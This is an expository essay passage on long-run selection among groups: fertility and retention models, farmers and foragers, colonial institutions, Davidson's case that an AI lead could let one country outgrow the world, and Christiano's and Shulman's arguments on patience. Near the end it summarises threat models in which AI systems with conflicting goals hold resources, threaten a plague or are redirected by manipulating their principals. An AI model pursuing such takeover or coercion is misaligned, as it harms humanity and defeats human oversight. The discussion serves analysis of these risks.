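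We can work it out for the example from Arenberg and colleagues. Count a high-type woman as 1 and call a low-type woman's value *v*. She has 0.2475 low-type daughters, each worth *v*, and 0.0825 high-type daughters, each worth 1. A typical line shrinks to 0.987 of its size each generation, so her value must satisfy

0.987 × v = 0.2475 × v + 0.0825

which gives a *v* of about 0.11. A low-type woman has more than a quarter as many daughters as a high-type woman, but only a ninth of the long-run effect, because most of her daughters will also have small families. Low-type women are about 25% of the settled population and the ancestors of only 3.5% of the distant future one.

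In the same calculation, keeping members matters almost as much as having children once people can return. Raising high-type births by 1% adds 0.95 percentage points to the population's growth per generation. Raising retention by 1%, from 80% to 80.8%, adds 0.82 points. Extra births add slightly more because some descendants of the daughters who leave come back.

Reproductive value counts descendants, who needn't share their ancestors' values. In the example, 75.5% of a woman's distant descendants will be high type whichever type she was. If people drop their old values when they switch groups, the groups' starting sizes don't affect the final mix of values, which depends entirely on how many children each group has and how often people move from each group to the others. Reproductive value is informative about values only insofar as families pass down something that survives a switch, such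 as a language or a moral outlook that leavers take with them.

### Values learned from teachers and successful people

The two-type model takes retention as given. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, suggest why it might be low in modern societies. Their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* discusses the fall in birth rates alongside *nonparental transmission*, or learning values from people other than one's parents.

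A way of life, unlike genes, can spread through pupils, colleagues and admirers as well as children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) reviews this argument and later versions of it. Far fewer people can become chief executives than parents, so competition for prestigious positions is stiff, and people who put off having children have an advantage in it. Those who succeed are more visible than ordinary parents, and many people can copy them at once. Teachers are especially well placed to be copied because they pass on the value of education and are also examples of what it leads to.

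An example shows how such a trait could outcompete others. Suppose a teacher has no children, but two of the several hundred girls she teaches adopt her way of life because of her. She leaves two successors. A mother with two daughters, each with an 80% chance of keeping her way of life, leaves 1.6 on average, so the teacher's way of life spreads faster.

In their later book, *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd argue that people imitate the beliefs that bring professional success, and that smaller families follow as a side effect. They treat the Amish and the Hutterites, another communal Anabaptist group, as exceptions that fit the theory. Both groups are fairly wealthy, but their customs block the usual channels through which outsiders' values would reach their children. Robin Hanson, who quotes the book in his post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, is surprised that they show so little interest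 in what these exceptions mean for the future.

Colleran describes later models of when low-fertility values can spread despite selection for high fertility. In one by Kendal and colleagues, they can spread even if that selection is strong, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. In one by Borenstein and colleagues, contact between communities lets low-fertility values reach people whose own community has little education. If this is right, a high-fertility group can't keep these values out just by limiting its own schooling, because its neighbours' schooling also affects it.

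There is some doubt about how much of the fall in births this explains. Modelers typically assume that high-status people have fewer children, and Colleran points out that this doesn't explain why they had fewer in the first place. It is also hard to distinguish copying successful people from responding sensibly to the cost of raising children in an economy that rewards education. Rogers (1988) makes a more basic objection in *Does biology constrain culture*, arguing that if learning from others regularly lowered people's fitness, selection should have changed how they learn. He didn't think Boyd and Richerson had conclusively shown otherwise. The objection is stronger over thousands of generations than over the last two centuries, which is a very short time for human learning habits to evolve.

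Low-fertility values can last in a population, but only if they keep recruiting children from higher-fertility families. In the settled population of the two-type example, three quarters of each new low-type generation are daughters of high-type mothers. The low type would almost disappear within a few generations if the high type stopped losing children to it.

### New reasons for small families

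Low fertility could also last if reasons for having small families appear faster than selection can make people resistant to them. In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) use a model to compare two versions of this competition between inherited preferences and lifestyles picked up from others. Collins and Page discuss this model.

The first version has a single low-fertility lifestyle, which 80% of people are open to at the start. Parents pass on their preferences faithfully, so births eventually recover. In the second version, people have several preferences that affect family size, and these can differ from their parents' preferences. The descendants of people who resisted one low-fertility lifestyle may therefore adopt the next.

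As a rough calculation, suppose that the 20% of people who are closed to the current lifestyle have 2.6 children each while everyone else has 1.6. The resistant group then reaches half the population in about three generations. The process would keep resetting if a new lifestyle caught on every 90 years or so and appealed to resistant families as much as to anyone else. If families that resisted one lifestyle tended to resist the next as well, new ones would have to arrive faster or be more attractive. Collins and Page expect the supply of new lifestyles to run low, but we can't determine from the model whether it will.

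Arenberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without any new inventions. The two types in their model never change, and the population keeps shrinking because children steadily leave one type for the other. They also point out that the first version of Kolk's model does not specify the high type's birth rate. If that rate is below replacement, the high type will take over completely, but the population will still decline.

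### The dispute with Collins and Page

Collins and Page also allow for imperfect inheritance, with a heritability of only 0.3, yet selection in their equation always raises fertility. The two models differ in the fertility they assign to children who don't take after their parents. In Collins and Page's equation, these children revert to the current average, which earlier selection has already raised, so the gains accumulate. In the two-type model, they have the low type's 0.33 daughters, however common the high type has become. The first assumption suits a trait that depends on many genes, while the second suits a strict community that loses members to a mainstream where families stay small.

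Arenberg and colleagues object that Collins and Page don't account for people wanting fewer children than their parents had for cultural or economic reasons. Taken literally, the equation implies that fertility rises in every country that has finished its decline, which isn't what developed countries have experienced over the past half-century. They add that birth rates have fallen in nearly all the developing countries they examined, including among the most fertile groups in India. This second objection is weaker, because Collins and Page apply their equation only after a country's decline is over. But it raises the possibility that even the high type's fertility will fall below replacement, in which case the total population would shrink even if every child stayed.

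### What a group would need to pass the test

Defenders of the growth view have a good reply, that some groups may combine high fertility with few enough members leaving. Arenberg and colleagues accept that such groups could arise, and in their model one is enough to return the whole population to growth. They doubt that this will happen, because most social traits pass only imperfectly from parents to children. But an average over most traits is weak evidence about a community that organises its whole life around keeping its young people.

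Selection among groups would also favour those that keep their members. Suppose a church splits into a relaxed branch, whose women have an average of 1.8 daughters and keep 55% of them in the branch, and a strict branch, whose women have 1.4 and keep 90%. The relaxed branch shrinks by 1% per generation, while the strict one grows by 26%. After ten generations, the strict branch has grown about elevenfold relative to the relaxed one, although a forecast based only on birth rates would have favoured the relaxed branch.

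Galiani and Sosa model this case. The transmission formula they build on implies that a larger group can keep the same share of its children even if parents' own efforts succeed less often. A group with 1.5 daughters per woman needs to keep two thirds of them. To do so, parents' own efforts must succeed 66% of the time when the group is 2% of the population, but only 52% when it is 30%. So keeping enough children gets easier as the group grows, provided that parents don't relax their efforts, as they have reason to do in this kind of model.

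Even a group that grows quickly and keeps most of its members would not become the whole population. If its women had 3 daughters each and 85% of those daughters stayed, while women outside the group had 0.8 daughters each, the group would multiply by 2.55 each generation for as long as it had room. The outsiders' share of the population would level off at about a fifth, and nearly all of them would be recent leavers or the children and grandchildren of leavers.

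## The view that power over resources and institutions outweighs numbers

People who hold this view think headcount is a poor measure of influence, because some people have far more wealth, weapons, public office or prestige than others. A landowner has more say over a valley's future than any tenant, and an official who writes a school curriculum reaches more children than any parent. In Crawford's terms, average influence differs so much between groups that the number of members hardly matters.

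A fixed advantage per head only delays the point at which a faster-growing rival overtakes a small group. To stay ahead, the small group needs an advantage that keeps growing, for instance because its economy grows faster than its rival's population. Alternatively, it can use its power early to set up something that later majorities keep, such as a language or a system of property law. Some minorities have done this, but the spread of farming seems to be a case where numbers mattered more.

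### How farmers displaced foragers

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats the rise of agriculture as something competition forced on people. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations. When growing populations led farmers and foragers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win, and the foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers, yet after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose it for humanity.

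Ancient DNA provides a check on this account in Europe, where the first farmers came from Anatolia and differed genetically from local foragers. If foragers had mostly learned to farm from their neighbours, later farmers would carry mostly forager ancestry. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated both groups moving, having children and competing across a map of Europe. They gave each forager a yearly chance of taking up farming, which rose with the proportion of farmers nearby. The learning rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 people from the period was about 0.1% a year, which they interpret as one farmer in a thousand converting one forager each year at the edge of the expansion. The two groups also seem to have had very few children together. So farmers largely replaced foragers, as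 Assadi's account would suggest.

In the same simulations, farming advanced at about one kilometre a year, and modest changes in the rate of learning had almost no effect on that speed but a large effect on ancestry. At learning rates above 0.3% a year, farmer ancestry ended up below half across most of the simulated landscape. With only a little more learning, farming would have taken over just as quickly, but most farmers would have descended from foragers. The spread of a way of life is therefore poor evidence that the families who brought it were equally successful.

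There is less evidence that farmers and foragers fought over land. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, used 67 ancient genomes to model the route from Anatolia through the Balkans into central Europe. They estimate that farmers had an effective population about five times that of foragers. (Effective population is a size inferred from genetic diversity, and it is usually smaller than a headcount.) They also estimate that competition between the two groups was about 20% of full strength, which could mean that they overlapped in only a fifth of the resources they used. That figure applies only to the northern part of the route, because the researchers assumed full competition further south. Farmers and foragers lived near each other for many generations, in some places for thousands of years, and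 mixed more as time went on. Farmers may have come to outnumber foragers partly by settling land that foragers seldom used.

Foragers who took up farming early enough could also join the fast-growing populations. *Out-of-Anatolia* (2025), based on 30 new ancient genomes, reports that local foragers in western Anatolia adopted farming practices and mixed with people arriving from the east. Their joint descendants later founded the farming societies of southeastern Europe.

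The farming transition is still strong evidence that numbers matter, since farmers outnumbered foragers and their way of life prevailed even though it made people less healthy. But farmers were numerous because they got more food from the land, so it's hard to tell how much of their success came from numbers and how much from controlling a better resource.

### More people, more inventions

A large population might also create its own advantages. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that an invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people then produce twice as many useful ideas. His simplest model has three parts:

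- Output is A × pᵅ on a fixed amount of land, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
- Population adjusts until income per head returns to a fixed level, so better technology ends up supporting more people at the same standard of living.
- Technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person.

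Together these give

growth rate of population = g ÷ (1 − α) × population

If land's share of output is one third, then a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Those people speed up invention, which supports still more people, so population grows faster the larger it gets. Kremer's data fit this for most of history. By his figures, world population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% a year from then to 1600. Growth reached about 2% a year in the 1960s, then slowed as richer people had fewer children, an effect the simple model leaves out.

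He also found a natural experiment in the melting of the ice around 10,000 BC, which raised the seas and cut several regions off from each other. If population drives invention, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have been furthest ahead in technology when contact resumed around 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
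| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

The larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology was. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would rank the same by technology as by land area by chance only one time in 24.

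But four regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size, for example in which plants and animals people could domesticate. When Kremer fits the model to the Old World's density, it predicts about 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, around a sixth of his estimate of the real figure. The experiment supports the idea that population affects technology, but it doesn't show that population was the main cause of the differences between the regions.

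A group's own size determines its technology only while it is isolated from other groups' ideas. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer because its skills and institutions let it use inventions made elsewhere. He thinks differences in institutions may explain most of the variation in countries' research output over short periods. So a fast-growing group may well speed up invention worldwide, but it gains on its rivals only if it can use the results better than they can or keep them to itself.

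### Founders who set the terms for later arrivals

The geographer Wilbur Zelinsky argued in his 1973 book *The Cultural Geography of the United States* that the first people to establish a lasting society in a place shape its culture long afterwards, which he called the doctrine of first effective settlement. In a passage quoted in Saint-Andre's *The Anglosphere in America*, Zelinsky says that the doctrine holds "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". A few hundred colonists, or even a few score, could shape a place's culture more than tens of thousands of immigrants who arrive generations later. He compares this to founder effects in biology, where a small founding population passes its particular mix of genes to its descendants. The first American colonists were also an unusual sample, with a far higher share of religious dissenters than the countries they left.

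The likely reason is that immigrants join a society with established institutions. They need its language to find work, its courts to enforce a contract and its schools for their children. If they arrive a few thousand at a time, each group is a minority, even if immigrants and their descendants eventually outnumber the founders' descendants.

Zelinsky's own example, the northeastern United States, could also support the view that birth rates decide the future. About 20,000 English settlers had reached New England by 1640, and the region's population grew, mainly through births, to about a million by 1790. The founders arrived first, but they also multiplied about fiftyfold before the mass immigration of the nineteenth century. The doctrine may also be somewhat circular, since it counts only settlements that proved "effective" and leaves out failed colonies such as Raleigh's in North Carolina.

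The better evidence comes from places that kept their founders' institutions after the founders' descendants became a minority. Most Americans now have mainly non-English ancestry, but they speak English and live mostly under law that grew out of English common law. Louisiana's private law is an exception. It still follows a civil code with French and Spanish roots, although French speakers have long been a small minority there.

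### Languages that ruling minorities imposed

Conquerors have sometimes changed the language of a population much larger than their own. The Magyars took over the Carpathian Basin around 900, and Hungarians still speak a language related to some in western Siberia, although genetically they closely resemble their central European neighbours. Turkish spread across Anatolia after Turkic groups arrived in the eleventh century, but most of the ancestry of people in Turkey today comes from earlier inhabitants. Latin displaced nearly all the local languages in Gaul and Spain over several centuries without Italians replacing the local population.

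This language spread through people other than parents, on a scale birth rates would not predict. A language that gives access to courts, armies, trade and government posts is worth learning, and people who have learned it have reason to raise their children in it. After enough generations the old language has few native speakers, and parents pass on the new one like any other.

But ruling minorities don't reliably get this result. After 1066 the Normans held most of the land in England and nearly all the high offices, yet their descendants came to speak English, though with many French words. The Manchus ruled China from 1644 to 1912, but their language has almost disappeared. In both cases the rulers adopted the language of the people they ruled, which fits the growth view. Language is an imperfect guide to values, though, since a population can change what it speaks and keep much of its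 religion or family life.

### Colonial rules that outlived the colonists

The best-known statistical case for lasting institutions is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. They argue that European empires set up different institutions depending on whether Europeans could survive in a place. Where disease killed most newcomers, few settled, and the colonisers built states designed to extract resources. Where settlers survived, they demanded the property protections they had at home. Both kinds of institution tended to persist after independence.

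Comparing institutions with incomes couldn't establish this, because rich countries can afford better institutions. The three economists therefore used historical death rates among European soldiers, sailors and bishops to predict how secure property is in 64 former colonies today. If those death rates affect modern incomes only through institutions, economists can use the predicted differences in institutions to estimate their effect on income. Critics doubt that condition, since settlers also brought schooling and other skills. The three economists estimated that improving Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

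David Albouy challenged the death rates in a 2012 comment. He found that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. He also objected that the data mixed rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of them on campaign, in a way that favoured the hypothesis. When he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer robust. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had discarded almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had coded the campaigns inconsistently. They also showed that their results held up even under extreme versions of his criticisms if they limited the influence of the highest death rates.

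The sevenfold figure deserves little weight after this exchange. The broader claim that colonial institutions persisted is more secure, since Albouy questions how well the data measure the effect and doesn't show that the institutions disappeared.

Only some of these colonies are evidence that power outweighs numbers. In Australia and the United States, settlers and their descendants became the majority, so their institutions spread along with their population. The extractive colonies are better evidence, because a small number of officials and soldiers set rules for a population that vastly outnumbered them. If those rules still affect incomes, a minority has shaped a majority's prospects for generations after leaving. That would show influence over how rich people are, but not that the minority decided what they value.

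### Why output can outgrow population

A group's total output is its population times its output per person, so total output grows at roughly the sum of their growth rates. Suppose one country's population shrinks by 0.5% a year while its output per person grows by 3%, and another's population and output per person both grow by 1%. After a century, the ratio of the first country's population to the second's has fallen to less than a quarter of its starting value, but the ratio of their total outputs has risen by almost 60%. How long the first country can keep gaining depends on how long its output per person can keep growing faster, and poorer countries often catch up by copying richer ones.

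For most of history, output and population grew together because extra food fed extra people. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* that growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, whereas income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. The fall in birth rates helps explain the difference. In Kremer's model, higher output leads to more people, who produce more ideas and still more output. That loop weakens when people respond to higher incomes by having fewer children.

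Tom Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could restore the loop without any births. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he supposes that a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the formula

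Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Kremer's equation for population has the same form, with people in place of output. If two economies follow this formula separately, the larger one grows faster and its lead keeps widening. Starting from a 60–40 split, the shares change as follows:

| Growth of the larger economy so far | Growth of the smaller economy so far | Larger economy's share |
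|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the split would stay at 60–40. The formula can't hold forever because it eventually gives infinite output, but Davidson's argument requires it to hold only until one economy is far larger than the others. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

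Davidson then considers what could stop the leader, starting with trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. If a country with 25% of world output stopped trading with the rest, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To pull ahead, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States has about 25% of world output and about 4% of the world's people. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share of output to about 70%, by comparison with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

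No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive, especially trade in computer chips. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept the loss if its economy could recover it within months or weeks. The country might also threaten to cut off trade to secure a deal that kept it ahead.

He is least sure about copying. Adopting a technology is usually easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. He expects much the same after AGI, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent that, the American government would have to block many profitable sales and stop a great deal of spying and hacking.

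Members of the winning group also have reason to distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first coalition. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

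He tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He doesn't know whether such a bloc would pass 90% of world output. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This analysis leaves out military intervention, a large omission because countries about to fall permanently behind would have strong reasons to act first.

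Population has no direct role in this argument, so a small group could win if it controlled enough machines. Davidson even considers a single company with a monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital. If that capital doubled every month for nine months, it would exceed the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely, though surprisingly plausible. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that even a small nation could do it with a long enough head start, because secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems held them and no human employees could leak them. The commenter adds that the rest of the world would have to refrain from attacking the nation or imposing a severe embargo.

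### Can a majority capture the institutions?

Supporters of the growth view can answer that institutions also compete, and that a constitution or church that weakens its members will lose ground to others, however long it has lasted. Assadi suggests that this might be hard to see at present because technology has changed so quickly in recent centuries that no set of institutions has had time to spread everywhere before conditions changed again. If technological progress slows, selection may have time to work, unless a world government, close coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders limits competition.

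This is a fair reason not to assume that today's constitutions will last for thousands of years. But selection among institutions needn't favour large families. A state might defeat its rivals because it collects taxes efficiently or builds better weapons, even if its citizens have few children. Competition would support the growth view only if it favoured institutions that raise birth rates, or at least let the largest group take control of whichever institutions survive.

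Elections make the second possibility realistic. If every adult has one vote and anyone can hold office, influence per head is roughly equal at the ballot box, and a growing group's power follows its numbers. It follows with a delay, because fast-growing groups have many members too young to vote. Rules that require more than a simple majority delay it further. With an advantage of 10% per generation, a group that has reached half the electorate needs about seven more generations to reach two thirds and nearly twelve to reach three quarters. (Votes would also work very differently if one voter could make a million copies of itself.)

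In 1994, South Africa's first election open to all adults gave the black majority control of the government almost at once. Property changed hands much more slowly, partly because the new constitution protected it. A 2017 government audit found that white South Africans, about 8% of the population, owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals.

Inheritance helps explain why population growth gives a group so little extra power over resources. Suppose that people get all their property from their parents, who divide it equally among their children. A group with large families then has more heirs, but each inherits less, so the group's total property stays the same. To gain a larger share, its members must earn and save more than others, marry into property, or use political power to tax and redistribute it. Owners who reinvest patiently may even increase their share.

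Entrenched rules can also protect a minority's position for a long time. In Lebanon, a formula based on the 1932 census gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. The state has held no official census since, and the formula lasted long after Christians had ceased to be a majority. Parliament moved to an equal split only after the 1989 agreement that helped end the civil war. Such rules last as long as the majority accepts them or the people who command the army and police are willing to enforce them. AI systems might one day make enforcement more durable, since they could keep operating beyond a human career or lifetime.

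An institution can also change the people in a majority before they take it over. In AD 193 Septimius Severus, who came from a North African family, became Roman emperor, and in 212 his son Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. People from the provinces had reached the highest offices, but many of them had first learned Latin and adopted Roman law and customs.

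## The view that selection favours patience, whatever the values

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2013 that selection eventually favours people who are willing to give up something now for more influence later, almost regardless of what they want the influence for. A family that reinvests its rents makes this trade, and so does a sect that raises eight children per household. If he is right, the people who care about the long-run future will shape it, because they will adopt whatever brings influence, including large families if those work best.

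### Christiano's argument

His essay, *Why might the future be good?*, argues against a gloomy reading of Darwin in which competition strips away empathy and leaves only self-interest, as in some of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenarios. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. She does better to gather resources as he does, or to join others in stopping him, than to start making people happy while he spreads unopposed. She can spend her share on happiness once it is safe. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that lies far in the future. Rivals who follow it will behave alike for a long time, and selection can't separate them while they do.

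In the past, selection seems to have favoured some values over others, and Christiano offers an explanation. Animals, including people, seldom choose their actions by working backwards from a distant goal. They act on drives such as hunger and lust, and selection favoured the drives that happened to make them multiply. Similarly, a company that values expansion for its own sake can expand more easily than one with another purpose, which has trouble using expansion as a means without compromising that purpose.

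People also pass on their values imperfectly. A planner would like successors who want the same things, but children grow up with values of their own, and a foundation has to hire from the same pool as everyone else. If each generation of staff kept 90% of what remained of the founder's distinctive aims, about a third would be left after ten generations and 4% after thirty.

Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove both obstacles. If people built organisations or machines that planned well and passed on their values exactly, selection could act on the values themselves. It would not favour wanting more copies of one man over wanting more happy people. It would still favour concern for the distant future over concern for the present, because people who want something now use up their influence getting it. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, people who care about the future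 may have more children to shape it, and some politicians will give up victories today to influence the government of the next century.

If selection is neutral among far-sighted values, their starting proportions matter a great deal. Suppose 70% of all influence now serves near-term wants, 20% serves one vision of the far future and 10% serves another. If the near-term wants lose all their influence, the first vision ends up with two thirds of the total and the second with one third. Christiano expects people's long-term wishes to resemble the moral views they profess. He guesses that a future shaped by a mixture of those wishes would be perhaps ten times worse, by his own standards, than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits he is judging mostly from academics and intellectuals.

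A reader of the essay objected that planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against competitors built differently. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. He conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, before faithful copying was secure.

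### Patient households and the ownership of capital

Economists had worked out a version of this idea for wealth much earlier. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 3% counts well-being a year from now about 3% less than well-being today. It saves if capital earns more than 3% and spends its savings if capital earns less.

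In an economy where capital earns 4%, families with discount rates of 2% and 3% save, while a family with a rate of 5% runs down its wealth or borrows. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Once the return is below 3%, the family with the 3% rate starts spending its capital too. The return can settle at 2%, where only the most patient family is content to keep what it has.

In Ramsey's version the process stops earlier, because he assumed a level of income, which he called bliss, beyond which more money adds nothing to well-being. Families that reach it stop saving, so several can remain rich, and society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) drops the assumption of bliss and also bars households from borrowing against their future wages.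 In the model's steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

Later economists found that some economies of this kind never settle into Becker's steady state, though a continuous-time version does behave as Ramsey expected. Even when the patient household owns all the capital, the impatient ones still earn wages, vote and raise children. If a third of output goes to capital and two thirds to labour, the patient household receives that third plus its own wages.

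Small differences in patience compound, as differences in birth rates do. Suppose two families each earn 6% a year on their wealth, and one spends a sixth of this income while the other spends a third. The first family's fortune grows at 5% a year and the second's at 4%. If they start with equal wealth, the thriftier family is about 120 times as rich after 500 years (1.05⁵⁰⁰ ÷ 1.04⁵⁰⁰). If a group this thrifty began with 1% of all wealth and everyone else's wealth grew at 4%, it would own half after 480 years.

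However, few fortunes last five centuries, and a conspicuous one may attract thieves and tax collectors. If the thriftier family runs an extra 1% risk each year of losing everything, it has a 0.7% chance of keeping its fortune for 500 years. Its expected wealth is then only about 80% of the other family's, even though it would be 120 times as rich if it kept its fortune.

The result also requires patience to be passed down from one generation to the next. Ramsey also considered a case where nobody cares about heirs, and everyone starts working life with no capital and spends all their savings before death. Patient people still save more when they are young. But as one saver ages and spends, another is starting out, so patient people as a class hold a constant amount of capital and their lead over others doesn't grow. Christiano's worry about bad copying has the same basis, since a fortune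 can compound for 500 years only if some twenty generations of heirs keep reinvesting it.

### When markets reward patience

Savers also have to choose what to invest in, and a patient fool may lose money. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that among equally patient traders, those who make accurate predictions end up with the wealth. In 2006 Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed patience and accuracy together. They assumed *complete markets*, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event, and an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits. In the simplest case, where chance works the same way every year, a trader's survival depends on

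survival index = ln(discount factor) − average error in beliefs

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. The error is the logarithm of the ratio of each event's true probability to the probability the trader gave it, averaged over what actually happens. It is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct. The trader with the highest index ends up with nearly everything.

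In a simple example, everyone's income depends on one toss of a fair coin each year. One trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and another has 0.96. If both know that the coin is fair, the more patient one ends up with the wealth. But if the patient trader believes that heads comes up 60% of the time, the less patient one ends up with it instead, because the error subtracts about 0.020 from the patient trader's index while the extra patience adds only 0.010. The two effects would cancel if the patient trader put the chance of heads at about 57%.

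A trader's other tastes don't affect the index. If they have the same patience and beliefs, a miser does as well as a philanthropist, and a bold trader does as well as a cautious one. This is probably the closest result in economics to a proof of Christiano's claim, but it depends on both of Blume and Easley's assumptions.

They found that the result can fail when markets are incomplete. Some bets are unavailable in such markets, so accurate traders can't profit from every mistake that others make. A trader who overestimates the return on an investment may also save more as a result, and eventually own more than a trader who judged it correctly. Tastes other than patience can then affect who survives. Real markets are very incomplete over the periods Christiano has in mind. Nobody can buy insurance against a revolution in 2400, or against great-grandchildren giving the family fortune to a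 cause its founder opposed.

Output that keeps growing causes a different problem. In the standard theory of saving, a household's consumption grows at

(interest rate − discount rate) ÷ γ

where γ measures how much the household dislikes having its consumption vary over time. If the interest rate is 5% and two households both have discount rates of 1%, one with a γ of 1 raises its consumption by 4% a year and one with a γ of 2 by only 2%. After a century the first household's consumption has grown about seven times as much, although neither household is more patient than the other.

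### What it costs to want something besides growth

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, used an extreme case to consider how much values other than expansion slow a civilisation down. Two neighbouring civilisations begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts seem likely to win, since they devote no resources to happiness.

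Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can expand first and create happy lives later. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, which would need vast stores of maps and engineering knowledge. An instruction to build happy societies at the end might need a billionth more storage and slow the probes by a trillionth. After a journey of ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

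In an endless race, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the outcome. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after a few billion light years. Shulman also expects probes to preserve their instructions far better than animals preserve their genes, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors.

This works because the Eudaimonians can postpone what they want. They would fall behind if they insisted on happy crews along the way, or refused to take planets that already had life. They might also have to keep using resources to defend the systems they had settled. And they need to know when to stop racing, since competitors at a frontier can be tempted to burn whole solar systems for a tiny gain in speed. Humans might lack that self-control, but Shulman points out that programming it into a probe is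 a different problem from finding a person who has it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano returned to the subject with a more precise claim. Suppose AI systems whose goals conflict with ours control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued from symmetry that if the humans split into 99 groups, and each can gain influence as well as the AI can, each should end up with at least as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99% of the total.

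The symmetry requires humans to be able to copy whatever the AI does. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that gives the group about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence it can decide how to use later. Copying is easy if the strategy is to make money, because the only difference is whose account the money goes into. It is harder if the strategy is to work with people who share one's values, because a minority has fewer of them.

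Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and several of them arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others:

- People may learn to build intelligent machines without learning to control what the machines want. Anyone who happens to share the machines' goals could then use them, and nobody else could. He considers this the most important exception.
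- Institutions may work better when they pursue things that are easy to measure, which would give an advantage to people who value those things.
- Groups with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to agree on a compromise and act together.
- Some values may be easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits.

Humans also have weaknesses that an AI might not share. An AI could threaten to release a plague, and humans might have no equivalent threat. Someone could also redirect an AI without attacking it, by manipulating the people whose wishes it serves.

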